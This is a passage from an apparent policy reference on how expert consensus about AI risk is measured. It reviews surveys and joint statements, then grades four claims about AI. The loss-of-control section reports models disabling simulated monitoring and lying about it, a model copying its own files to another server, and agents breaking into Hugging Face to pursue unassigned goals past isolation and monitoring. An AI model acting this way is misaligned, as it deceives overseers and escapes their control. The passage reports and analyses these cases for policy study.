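That information would often be useful, because experts have not settled how to assess these models. The Act's code of practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods for modelling systemic risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are. Two members of the panel might examine the same model and disagree about the danger only because they trust different tests. An official who receives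 an alert would want to know this before ordering a company to withdraw a product, and a paragraph from the minority would be enough to tell her.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants AI researchers to build scientific consensus on AI policy themselves. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that over 16,000 people attended in 2024, take charge of this. He distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. In his view, the International AI Safety Report synthesises evidence well and should stick to that, while nobody is forming a consensus. He wrote this before the UN panel existed.

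The conference could try several parts of his plan with few resources. A standing group would work on consensus all year, a special track would collect papers on the subject, and the conference would hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the event.

Forming a consensus is a different job from that of the Owls, who would only report whether one exists. Scientists normally stop arguing when they run out of objections, but conference organizers who have promised policymakers an answer have a reason to hurry them. Any agreement might then come partly from the wish to be useful, which Collins and Evans would call extrinsic politics. This pressure would exist even though Bommasani doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything and wants room for debate and uncertainty.

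Bommasani chooses fairly technical examples. One is which tests of AI models researchers should trust, and the other is where a law should draw the line for which models it covers. Some researchers favour a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, some reject it as a poor measure of risk, and some would accept it only in combination with other measures. Bommasani sets out these positions and the reasons for them clearly. Where to draw the line is partly a political question, because a low threshold burdens more companies and a high one misses more models. He accepts this for tests, where he leaves the size of the burden to policymakers.

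The surveys come closest to what the Owls would do. If the conference asked the same question before and after, it would learn how many researchers held each view and how many had changed their minds. The IPCC and the UN panel measure neither. But the people at a large conference are not the core set on any particular question, and Bommasani admits that the AI industry is heavily represented among those who attend, run and fund this one. The organisers could partly address this by asking respondents what they work on and who pays them, and by reporting the specialists' answers separately.

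## Surveys and forecasting panels as measures of expert opinion on AI

Bommasani's idea of surveying researchers at NeurIPS has a precedent in AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors who publish at NeurIPS and similar venues four times since 2016. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel infer expert opinion from the literature or from their members' discussions. A survey asks the experts directly, so it gives a ministry something closer to what it would want from the Owls. How useful the answers are depends on who gives them and on the exact question.

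### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest edition. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 percent, and removed those from people they had invited by mistake.

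The best-known question asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. The combined forecast was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

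The organisers also ask when machines could fully take over every occupation. In the latest survey the combined forecast for this was 2098, which is 56 years after the forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is odd, because such machines could also do every job. In 2023 the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think the definitions and wording may explain part of it. The two dates may come from different people, because each participant answers a random selection of the questions, but random selection should also make the two groups similar. It is therefore hard to see what besides the definitions and wording could have caused most of the gap.

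The organisers ask for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If few answers lie between 5 and 10 percent, the median jumps from 5 to 10 once just over half of respondents choose 10 or above. In the latest survey, 51 percent did so when the organisers combined three versions of the question.

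The same respondents disagreed about what to do. Asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. A minister who had seen only the extinction figures might have expected most researchers to want a slowdown. The respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72 percent wanting more or much more of it.

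When only 10 percent of the people invited to a survey respond, nobody can be sure that they think like those who didn't. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this problem about the 2023 edition, which had a response rate of 15 percent, and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. Grace's team compared groups of invited researchers and found that most had responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because the worried researchers within every group may have been more willing to answer. Grace has since defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings have led people to underrate them, perhaps partly because her team described them too briefly in 2022.

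*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives a different warning, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both biases could occur together, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also fear it more. The survey's organisers drew their list from venues where researchers at the leading companies now publish less, so they think the survey underrepresents these researchers, who know the most about the newest models.

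### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. It selects the experts largely for their standing. For example, most of the economists are professors, and nearly half come from the top 50 economics institutions. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and gave written reasons for their answers.

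LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses the word "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who took part, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The median expert's forecast of a technical milestone therefore reflects the views of more policy researchers than computer scientists. This mix may be sensible for a question about AI's effects on society, but Collins and Evans would object to it for a question about what models will be able to do.

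The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

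The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date was 2047. People often repeat "2050" without the condition. A 50 percent chance by 2050 if AGI arrives this century, multiplied by the 80 percent chance that it does, gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The panel's forecast would then reach 50 percent later, probably in the late 2050s.

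The panelists were also predicting what the panel would say rather than what AI will do. The institute had a good reason to ask for this, since somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, but the two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse. In a report on an earlier wave, the institute itself presented the panelists' predictions about one another as ordinary probabilities, and corrected the text after readers complained.

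A panel lets the institute follow the same people over time. It compared forecasts from the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is "technology of the century", like electricity. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent, but the experts' average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Most panelists stayed within one level of their first forecast.

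Some of the panel's forecasts can also be checked quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. When the eighth wave began, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a result of 3.1 hours. The forecast may still be right, but only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

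An Owl report on this forecast would have described the panel's opinion correctly, but a government that planned around it would probably have expected too little progress. Reports of expert forecasts should therefore also include how accurate the same people's similar forecasts have been. This is impossible for extinction forecasts, which is one reason to treat them more cautiously than forecasts of test scores.

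### One statement and five possible answers

In June 2023, a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists tested a much shorter kind of survey, which Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. Nearly every member of the group coordinated the survey at one institution and emailed the scientists there. The short email linked to a page with a single statement and five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Answering took about ten seconds, and the software kept only the respondent's institution and broad field with each answer.

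The coordinators asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of these, 6,807 answered, a response rate of 33.9 percent, compared with the 25 percent that Vickers and colleagues give for the leading survey on climate change. About 93 percent of the respondents agreed or strongly agreed.

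They chose a claim that hardly any scientist rejects because they wanted a baseline. Some respondents will always pick the neutral answer, click carelessly, enjoy being contrary, or hold that science never puts anything beyond reasonable doubt. If 93 percent agree with a claim this secure, then 93 percent agreement in a later survey using the same method shows a solid consensus. A reader who expected 100 percent might wrongly conclude that 7 percent of scientists reject the claim.

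At CONICET, the Argentine research council, only 78 percent agreed. Vickers and colleagues suspected that "beyond reasonable doubt" sounded awkward there, and that the coordinator had confused people by introducing herself as a philosopher. Six months later they asked again, this time with a Spanish sentence saying that scientific evidence shows a virus causes the disease. Of 143 respondents, 142 agreed and one was neutral. Scientific opinion at CONICET had presumably not changed in the meantime. The experiment is small and fewer people answered the second time, but it suggests that the wording of a statement can account for almost all of an apparent 22 percent of doubters.

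The survey by Vickers and colleagues is the closest thing to the Owls that anyone has tried. Researchers who study science ask scientists how far they agree with one exact claim, then report the distribution of answers without recommending a policy. They can also repeat the survey quickly, since this one took a month and a result within 72 hours looks possible. AI Impacts, by comparison, published its latest results 21 months after collecting them. Vickers and colleagues have since expanded their network from 30 to 80 institutions, with about 50,000 scientists.

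They differ from Collins and Evans on whom to ask. They defend a broad sample, arguing that people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices, that small groups of specialists can become echo chambers, and that scientists can judge a claim partly by how other scientists have received it. On COVID-19, 93.5 percent of physicists agreed, almost exactly the same share as other respondents. For Collins and Evans, that figure would show only that the physicists had accepted the virologists' conclusion. It adds nothing to the evidence about viruses, and on a disputed question it could hide doubts that only the specialists know about. On most questions, it would be sensible to survey widely and report the specialists' answers separately. A slider on which respondents rate their own expertise, which the coordinators are considering, would help.

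Vickers and colleagues report using the method on COVID-19 and on a question put to astrobiologists, 44.6 percent of whom replied, but they mention no survey on AI. The COVID-19 survey covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences, and left out scientists in industry, whose email addresses are seldom public. A survey on AI with the same coverage would miss computer scientists and the people who build the largest models. Adding computer science departments to the network should be easy. To reach company researchers, the organisers would need coordinators inside the companies, and employees would have to believe that their managers could not see their answers.

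### Statements that experts negotiate and sign

Governments also hear about expert agreement from joint statements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* continues a series that began with a 2025 conference in Singapore, where around a hundred participants from universities, companies and government institutes worked out which safety problems need research. A researcher who thinks loss of control is very unlikely and one who expects it within a decade can both want better tests of AI models, and both could support such a document. A minister can therefore learn very little from the word "consensus" in its title about how dangerous the contributors think AI is.

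The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries, who sign a short statement at the end. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, for example that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice six months later they warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and urged governments to prepare for emergencies together. Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists matters diplomatically. But the organisers choose whom to invite and only people who accept the text sign it, so the signatures don't show how many of the signatories' colleagues would refuse. The statements also combine a judgement about AI with advice to governments, two things that Collins and Evans would assign to different phases.

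The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence from 2023 stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including AI experts and public figures. It gives no probability, so someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 50 percent.

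Vickers and colleagues explain why lists of names are a poor measure of agreement. An American institute has collected over 1,000 "scientists" who doubt evolution, and a climate-sceptic organisation has nearly 2,000 signatures against the idea of a climate emergency. If "scientist" is defined that broadly, the world has at least ten million of them, so even 10,000 doubters would be compatible with a 99.9 percent consensus. The same arithmetic applies to lists with better science behind them. If 600 of the signatories of the extinction statement were AI researchers, they would equal 3 percent of the number AI Impacts invited to its latest survey. The other 97 percent might agree with the statement, disagree with it or never have seen it.

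*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, treats the extinction statement and a 2023 survey finding as proof of a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. In the survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 percent gave a lower chance. Some of them may well regard a 5 percent chance as a significant threat, so the claim could still be true. But nobody had asked them, as an Owl would have, whether they agreed with the claim in those words.

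### How the group and the wording change the result

Organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience a close variant of the AI Impacts extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent. The researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The Harvard organisers had added a qualification about "unimpeded" development and asked for a range instead of a number, and AI had advanced in the meantime. But the first likely reason they give for the difference is that the audience was self-selected, so its answers cannot be generalised beyond people who attend such talks.

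Smaller changes in who is surveyed can also affect the results. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022. Grace's team expanded the list to six venues for the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 editions, more than between any other two. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious explanation, but the change in respondents may account for some of the shift.

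Answers also depend on whether a survey names a risk or asks respondents to name one. Portfolio mentions another survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. When AI Impacts named the outcome and asked for a probability, half of its respondents gave at least 10 percent. Both results can be accurate, because a person can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else day to day. A politician could cite either to support a claim about what "AI researchers think", but neither alone fully describes their views.

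Definitions matter most in forecasts of human-level AI. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said AGI already exists.

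| Survey | Who answered | What they were forecasting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | Authors at six AI venues (1,580) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | The same sample | Machines can fully take over every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
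| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22 percent say now, two thirds now or within five years |

The Cybernews respondents could well agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel about what AI will be able to do in 2030. They were applying a much lower threshold for AGI, since a system could match a well-trained person on many tasks long before it outperformed the best tenth of professionals in every occupation. A minister who asks whether experts expect AGI soon could therefore be told that it is already here or that it will arrive around the middle of the century, by people who don't disagree about any fact. The small Cybernews poll is also weaker evidence about the profession than the larger surveys.

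### Why a spread of guesses is not a core set's view

After a scientific controversy has run for some years, the core set has formed its opinion through long argument. The gravitational-wave physicists considered Weber's arguments before they rejected his claims, and they reached a consensus that Collins could report. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey never exchanged their reasons. Their median of 10 percent for extinction summarizes separate guesses, and few of them would defend that figure against 5 or 20. About half of them gave less than 10 percent, a quarter gave between 10 and 25, and a quarter gave 25 or more, so a minister who asked for the consensus should be told that there isn't one.

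Most AI researchers surveyed about human extinction work on other subjects. Someone who published a paper on image recognition in 2023 has contributory expertise in image recognition, but Collins and Evans would give that person's opinion on extinction no special weight. A machine-learning researcher's knowledge of current systems is relevant to questions about capabilities in the next two years. But extinction also depends on how governments, companies and armies behave, which the researcher has no special knowledge of, and it is not clear that anybody has contributory expertise in the whole question.

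The minimal default position requires politicians not to misrepresent the experts, and even crude surveys can expose the most obvious misrepresentations. If a politician says that only a few eccentrics worry about AI causing a catastrophe, the AI Impacts results are strong evidence against the claim. Even if all of the roughly 18,000 researchers who did not answer thought the risk was zero, several hundred published researchers would still have put it at 10 percent or more. The same results refute the claim that scientists expect AI to destroy humanity, because most respondents gave a probability far below one half.

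Some researchers have respondents exchange reasons. In late 2025 the research group MIT FutureTech questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds and letting them revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include losses of over 100 billion dollars, which a single bad hurricane can cause. When the organisers asked for the three most worrying risks, the answers varied widely, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27 percent. Exchanging reasons had not made the experts agree on priorities, although it may have brought their estimates closer together.

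Interviews come closest to Collins's own method. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about whether AI systems could soon improve themselves faster and faster. Many of them work on the systems concerned, so on that question they are much closer to a core set than researchers who published in the six venues. The interviewers recorded the researchers' reasons as well as their conclusions, and found them divided on the risks, the timing and even the possibility of such an explosion. Twenty-five people are too few for meaningful percentages, and those from companies have an interest in how governments see their work. The interviews would still teach a reader more about why the experts disagree than another thousand answers to the extinction question.

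## Grading the consensus on four claims about AI

A survey gives a minister figures on expert opinion with little supporting argument, and the International AI Safety Report, which does set out the arguments, has no such figures. The Owls would give her a precisely worded claim and tell her how widely and firmly the relevant experts accept it. The four grades below, which no committee has issued, are this reference's illustration of what that might look like in December 2026. They are based on published evidence and public statements, whereas real Owls would also spend months talking to the specialists.

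### A scale with four steps

Collins and Evans's phrase "grades of consensus" needs a scale before anyone can use it. This one has four steps:

- Firm consensus: nearly all the relevant experts accept the claim, and the few who reject it no longer get a serious reply from their colleagues.
- Majority view with a serious minority: most of them accept it, but some who do the relevant work reject it, and the others still argue with them.
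- Open dispute: the experts have evidence that bears on the claim, they read it differently, and neither side is clearly the larger.
- No basis yet for an expert view: nobody has evidence or methods good enough to favour one answer, so even an expert is guessing.

The last step does not mean that a claim is false or unlikely. It can apply even when most experts give the same answer, since they may all be guessing.

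Phrases such as "materially helps" and "could escape" are vague, so each claim also needs a fixed meaning before it gets a grade.

### Cyber attackers: firm consensus

The first claim is that AI materially helps cyber attackers, meaning that they can do noticeably more with it than without it, or do the same with less time or skill. The relevant experts investigate break-ins, defend networks or test what models can do. They include security staff at AI companies, who see attempts to misuse their companies' models but also have a commercial interest in those models.

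Most of the evidence comes from investigations of real attacks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers were using AI, and that underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. One AI company had reported an intrusion in which its models did 80 to 90 percent of the work and humans stepped in only at the main decision points.

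The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers planted no way in, so models had to find their own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

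Its staff attached many caveats, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. They had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The staff also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what the claim is about. A model that can break in alone could presumably help a person who gets it without safeguards, but that is an inference, so the grade is based mainly on the investigations.

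According to some of the caveats, the findings may understate what the models can do. A median run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168, and a bigger budget or a human guide might have produced better results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's advice to read the findings "as a floor, not a ceiling". The article also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

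It is hard to find a specialist who rejects the claim, and cautious specialists object to stronger versions of it. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still thinks progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether AI had made attacks more frequent, because better detection could also explain the rise in reported attacks. They were also unsure whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

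The claim therefore gets the top grade, while "AI helps attackers more than defenders" would be an open dispute. A minister who cited the consensus on the first claim to support the second would misdescribe what experts think. The first claim's grade would fall if investigators compared attackers who used AI with similar ones who did not and found little difference. This comparison would be difficult because attackers rarely explain their methods.

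### Novices and biological weapons: open dispute

The second claim is that current models materially help novices make biological weapons, meaning that a person without laboratory training would be much more likely to succeed with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The relevant experts are virologists who do hands-on work, specialists in weapons programmes, and the few teams that run controlled trials. AI researchers know what a model can answer, but most have no special knowledge of what goes wrong at a laboratory bench. Some of the data is classified, and studying weapons directly may break laws or treaties, so part of the core set cannot argue in public.

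*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody received written procedures or help from a person.

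The researchers decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the chatbot group did so (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The chatbot group made more partial progress, with a larger share of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

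The conversation records suggest that the gain was limited because the models often got details wrong on a task that depended on exact answers, though they gave usable instructions for routine procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with chatbots thought less of the chatbots in the last week than in the second.

Nine successes in total are too few to show that chatbots do not help novices. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent, about four times as many as this one had. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, which were more than a year old by December 2026.

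Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the trial was published, and they describe several findings that point the other way. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. An Anthropic study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a weapon, although earlier studies had mostly found small effects or none. Several companies also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. The companies reported only that their tests had left this question open, though people sometimes cite the safeguards as a finding that the models do help.

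So the specialists have real evidence but weigh it differently. Some argue that most novices still cannot get the equipment and regulated materials or carry out the complex procedures. Others think chatbots already make the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. The International AI Safety Report identifies the members of both groups only through numbered references, so a minister would have to look up the papers to learn who they are. Hong and colleagues come closest to being named sceptics, but even they report a modest benefit and call for new tests as models improve.

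The grade is open dispute. A larger trial with the models of late 2026 could change it quickly. If the chatbot group did clearly better, the claim would probably become a majority view. If much stronger models again made little difference, most specialists might reject it, at least for people with no training. Some experts suspect that AI mainly helps people who already have some skill, and a trial of novices could not settle that.

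### Professional work by 2035: no basis yet

The third claim is that AI will match human professionals in most work by 2035. "Match" has to mean doing the work as well as a competent professional, whether or not an employer buys the system. No single profession has the expertise to judge the whole claim. AI researchers know the systems, people in each occupation know what their work involves, and economists know how firms adopt new tools. Few of these experts have debated the claim together.

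The main evidence for the claim is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the trend continued from the start of 2026 to the end of 2035, agents would be completing single tasks that take a person more than thirty years. Hardly anyone would defend that figure, but nobody can show where the trend will stop. The trend also comes from software, where, unlike in much professional work, a program can often check whether the answer is right.

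Other evidence suggests that gains shrink outside the laboratory. AI usually raises workers' productivity on a task by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies, but by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. Models also still fail at some simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones, though neither finding is strong evidence about AI in 2035.

Economists disagree about AI partly because they start from different assumptions about this claim. Daron Acemoglu, for example, forecasts only a small gain in productivity because he expects firms to find few tasks worth automating within ten years. Anton Korinek has modelled economies in which machines can eventually do every task and wages may collapse. Each reasons carefully from his assumption, but neither can use economics to determine which assumption is true.

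Many experts have given dates, but the AI Impacts forecasts for tasks and for occupations are half a century apart, which suggests that researchers have no settled opinion about 2035 to report.

The grade therefore doesn't yet support citing an expert view, but it doesn't justify a minister ignoring the possibility either. She can plan for several outcomes and say so, as long as she doesn't claim that experts expect any one of them. The grade would improve if researchers regularly measured AI systems on real work from a broad sample of occupations, and if forecasters predicted the results correctly for several years running. That would probably produce a majority view before 2035, if only because the date would be closer.

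### Escape from human control: open dispute

The last claim, that AI systems could escape human control, changes most with its wording. Almost nobody would deny it if "escape" included an agent that breaks a rule and is stopped the next day. Bengio and colleagues define escape more strictly, as a loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The most useful meaning of "could" is a chance large enough that governments should prepare for it.

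The relevant experts are researchers who test agents for deception and evasion, security engineers who design the environments that contain the agents, and people who investigate incidents. Being an eminent AI researcher is not enough to make someone a relevant expert, though several eminent researchers have taken up this work.

Until 2026 the evidence came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In another, researchers told a model that certain files were its own, and it copied them to a new server. Models usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. Models also could not reliably complete important steps towards copying themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks.

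In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the passages of its brief that Common Dreams quotes, the UN panel stresses that the agents were pursuing a goal their developers had not assigned. dpa-AFX reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated through a tool that nobody had designed for that purpose. Several layers of protection failed at once, including network isolation and monitoring.

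El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* describes a September meeting in New York at which speakers also cited security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system. Independent researchers, rather than the technology companies, had found the breaches.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes two ways specialists can read the incident at OpenAI. The immediate reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, so better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the incident and future systems need more of both. The more serious reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that is right, a more capable agent is more dangerous,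 because it pursues the wrong goal better and may learn to plan around the safeguards.

Several worried experts have publicly endorsed the graver reading. Bengio said in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). At the New York meeting, Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, and Nick Moës, of the policy organisation The Future Society, argued that either sheer chance or the models' very specific objectives had prevented a major catastrophe. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, worried about AI systems that improve their successors. Once people leave that process, she said, it becomes extremely hard to ensure that the systems pursue the intended objective. AI Safety Connect had convened the meeting to press for action, so the agreement there shows little about opinion in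 the field.

The best-known dissenters are Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build later systems to stay within limits. Mitchell considers the danger speculative and thinks it distracts from harms that AI already does. Bengio and colleagues describe, without naming anyone, the similar views that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. LeCun and Mitchell both made their arguments well before the summer of 2026. An agent that misbehaves and is stopped doesn't refute either of them, but the Owls would want to ask them again.

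The grade for the demanding version is open dispute. One could argue for a majority view with a serious minority, since about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10 percent or more. But few of them are specialists, and they answered in 2024. A new survey of specialists might well support the higher grade. Evidence about the two readings would matter more than a count. The sceptics' trust in monitoring would be harder to defend if agents kept trying to get out of well-built test environments, and tried more often as they became more capable. If better security and modest changes in training stopped such attempts, the worried side would lose its best example.

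### Whether the dispute over control is genuine

A minister who dislikes either side can call the controversy artificial, so Weinel's four tests are worth applying. The first is whether a claim is continuous with existing science. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI explain the risk with ordinary ideas from machine learning. For example, developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to satisfy the stand-in. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Worrying about the same mistake in a more powerful system doesn't require overturning existing theory.

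The dispute also passes the test of expertise. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early years of computing, and people who build and test AI systems raise it now. Bengio, Gleave and the evaluators at AISI all work among the relevant specialists. Some of the politicians and celebrities who repeat the warning do not, but they did not start the dispute.

The laboratory experiments and the published examinations of the Hugging Face incident easily count as supporting research. Before about 2020 the dispute might not have met this criterion so clearly, because most of the case rested on philosophical argument, although Weinel also accepts theory.

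Continuing disagreement is the hardest test. In 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell before a paying audience in Toronto on whether AI threatens human existence. That debate wouldn't satisfy Weinel, who wants an argument within the expert communities and treats publicity as separate. A few AI researchers ignore loss of control as not worth a reply. But others are in a live scientific argument with the researchers who design the tests. They dispute the experiments in detail, as the October review of the evidence did when it found the tests of situational awareness contested, and the designers respond by changing the tests.

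The controversy is therefore genuine, and a minister may not dismiss it as the work of cranks or lobbyists. She also may not claim that scientists are divided over everything. Whether company agents have acted outside their permitted limits is no longer in serious dispute, and presenting it as an open question would create a counterfeit controversy.

### How the record changed between February and December

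A committee grading the claim in early 2026 would have used the International AI Safety Report, published that February. The UN panel's brief appeared in September. Bengio led the work on both.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system |
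| Evidence of agents evading control | Rudimentary behaviour in laboratory settings | A real incident that reached another company's systems |
| Present systems | They lack the capabilities to pose such risks | Stopping one incident is no assurance that people can reliably control agents today |
| Severe outcomes | Experts disagree about the likelihood | No prediction |

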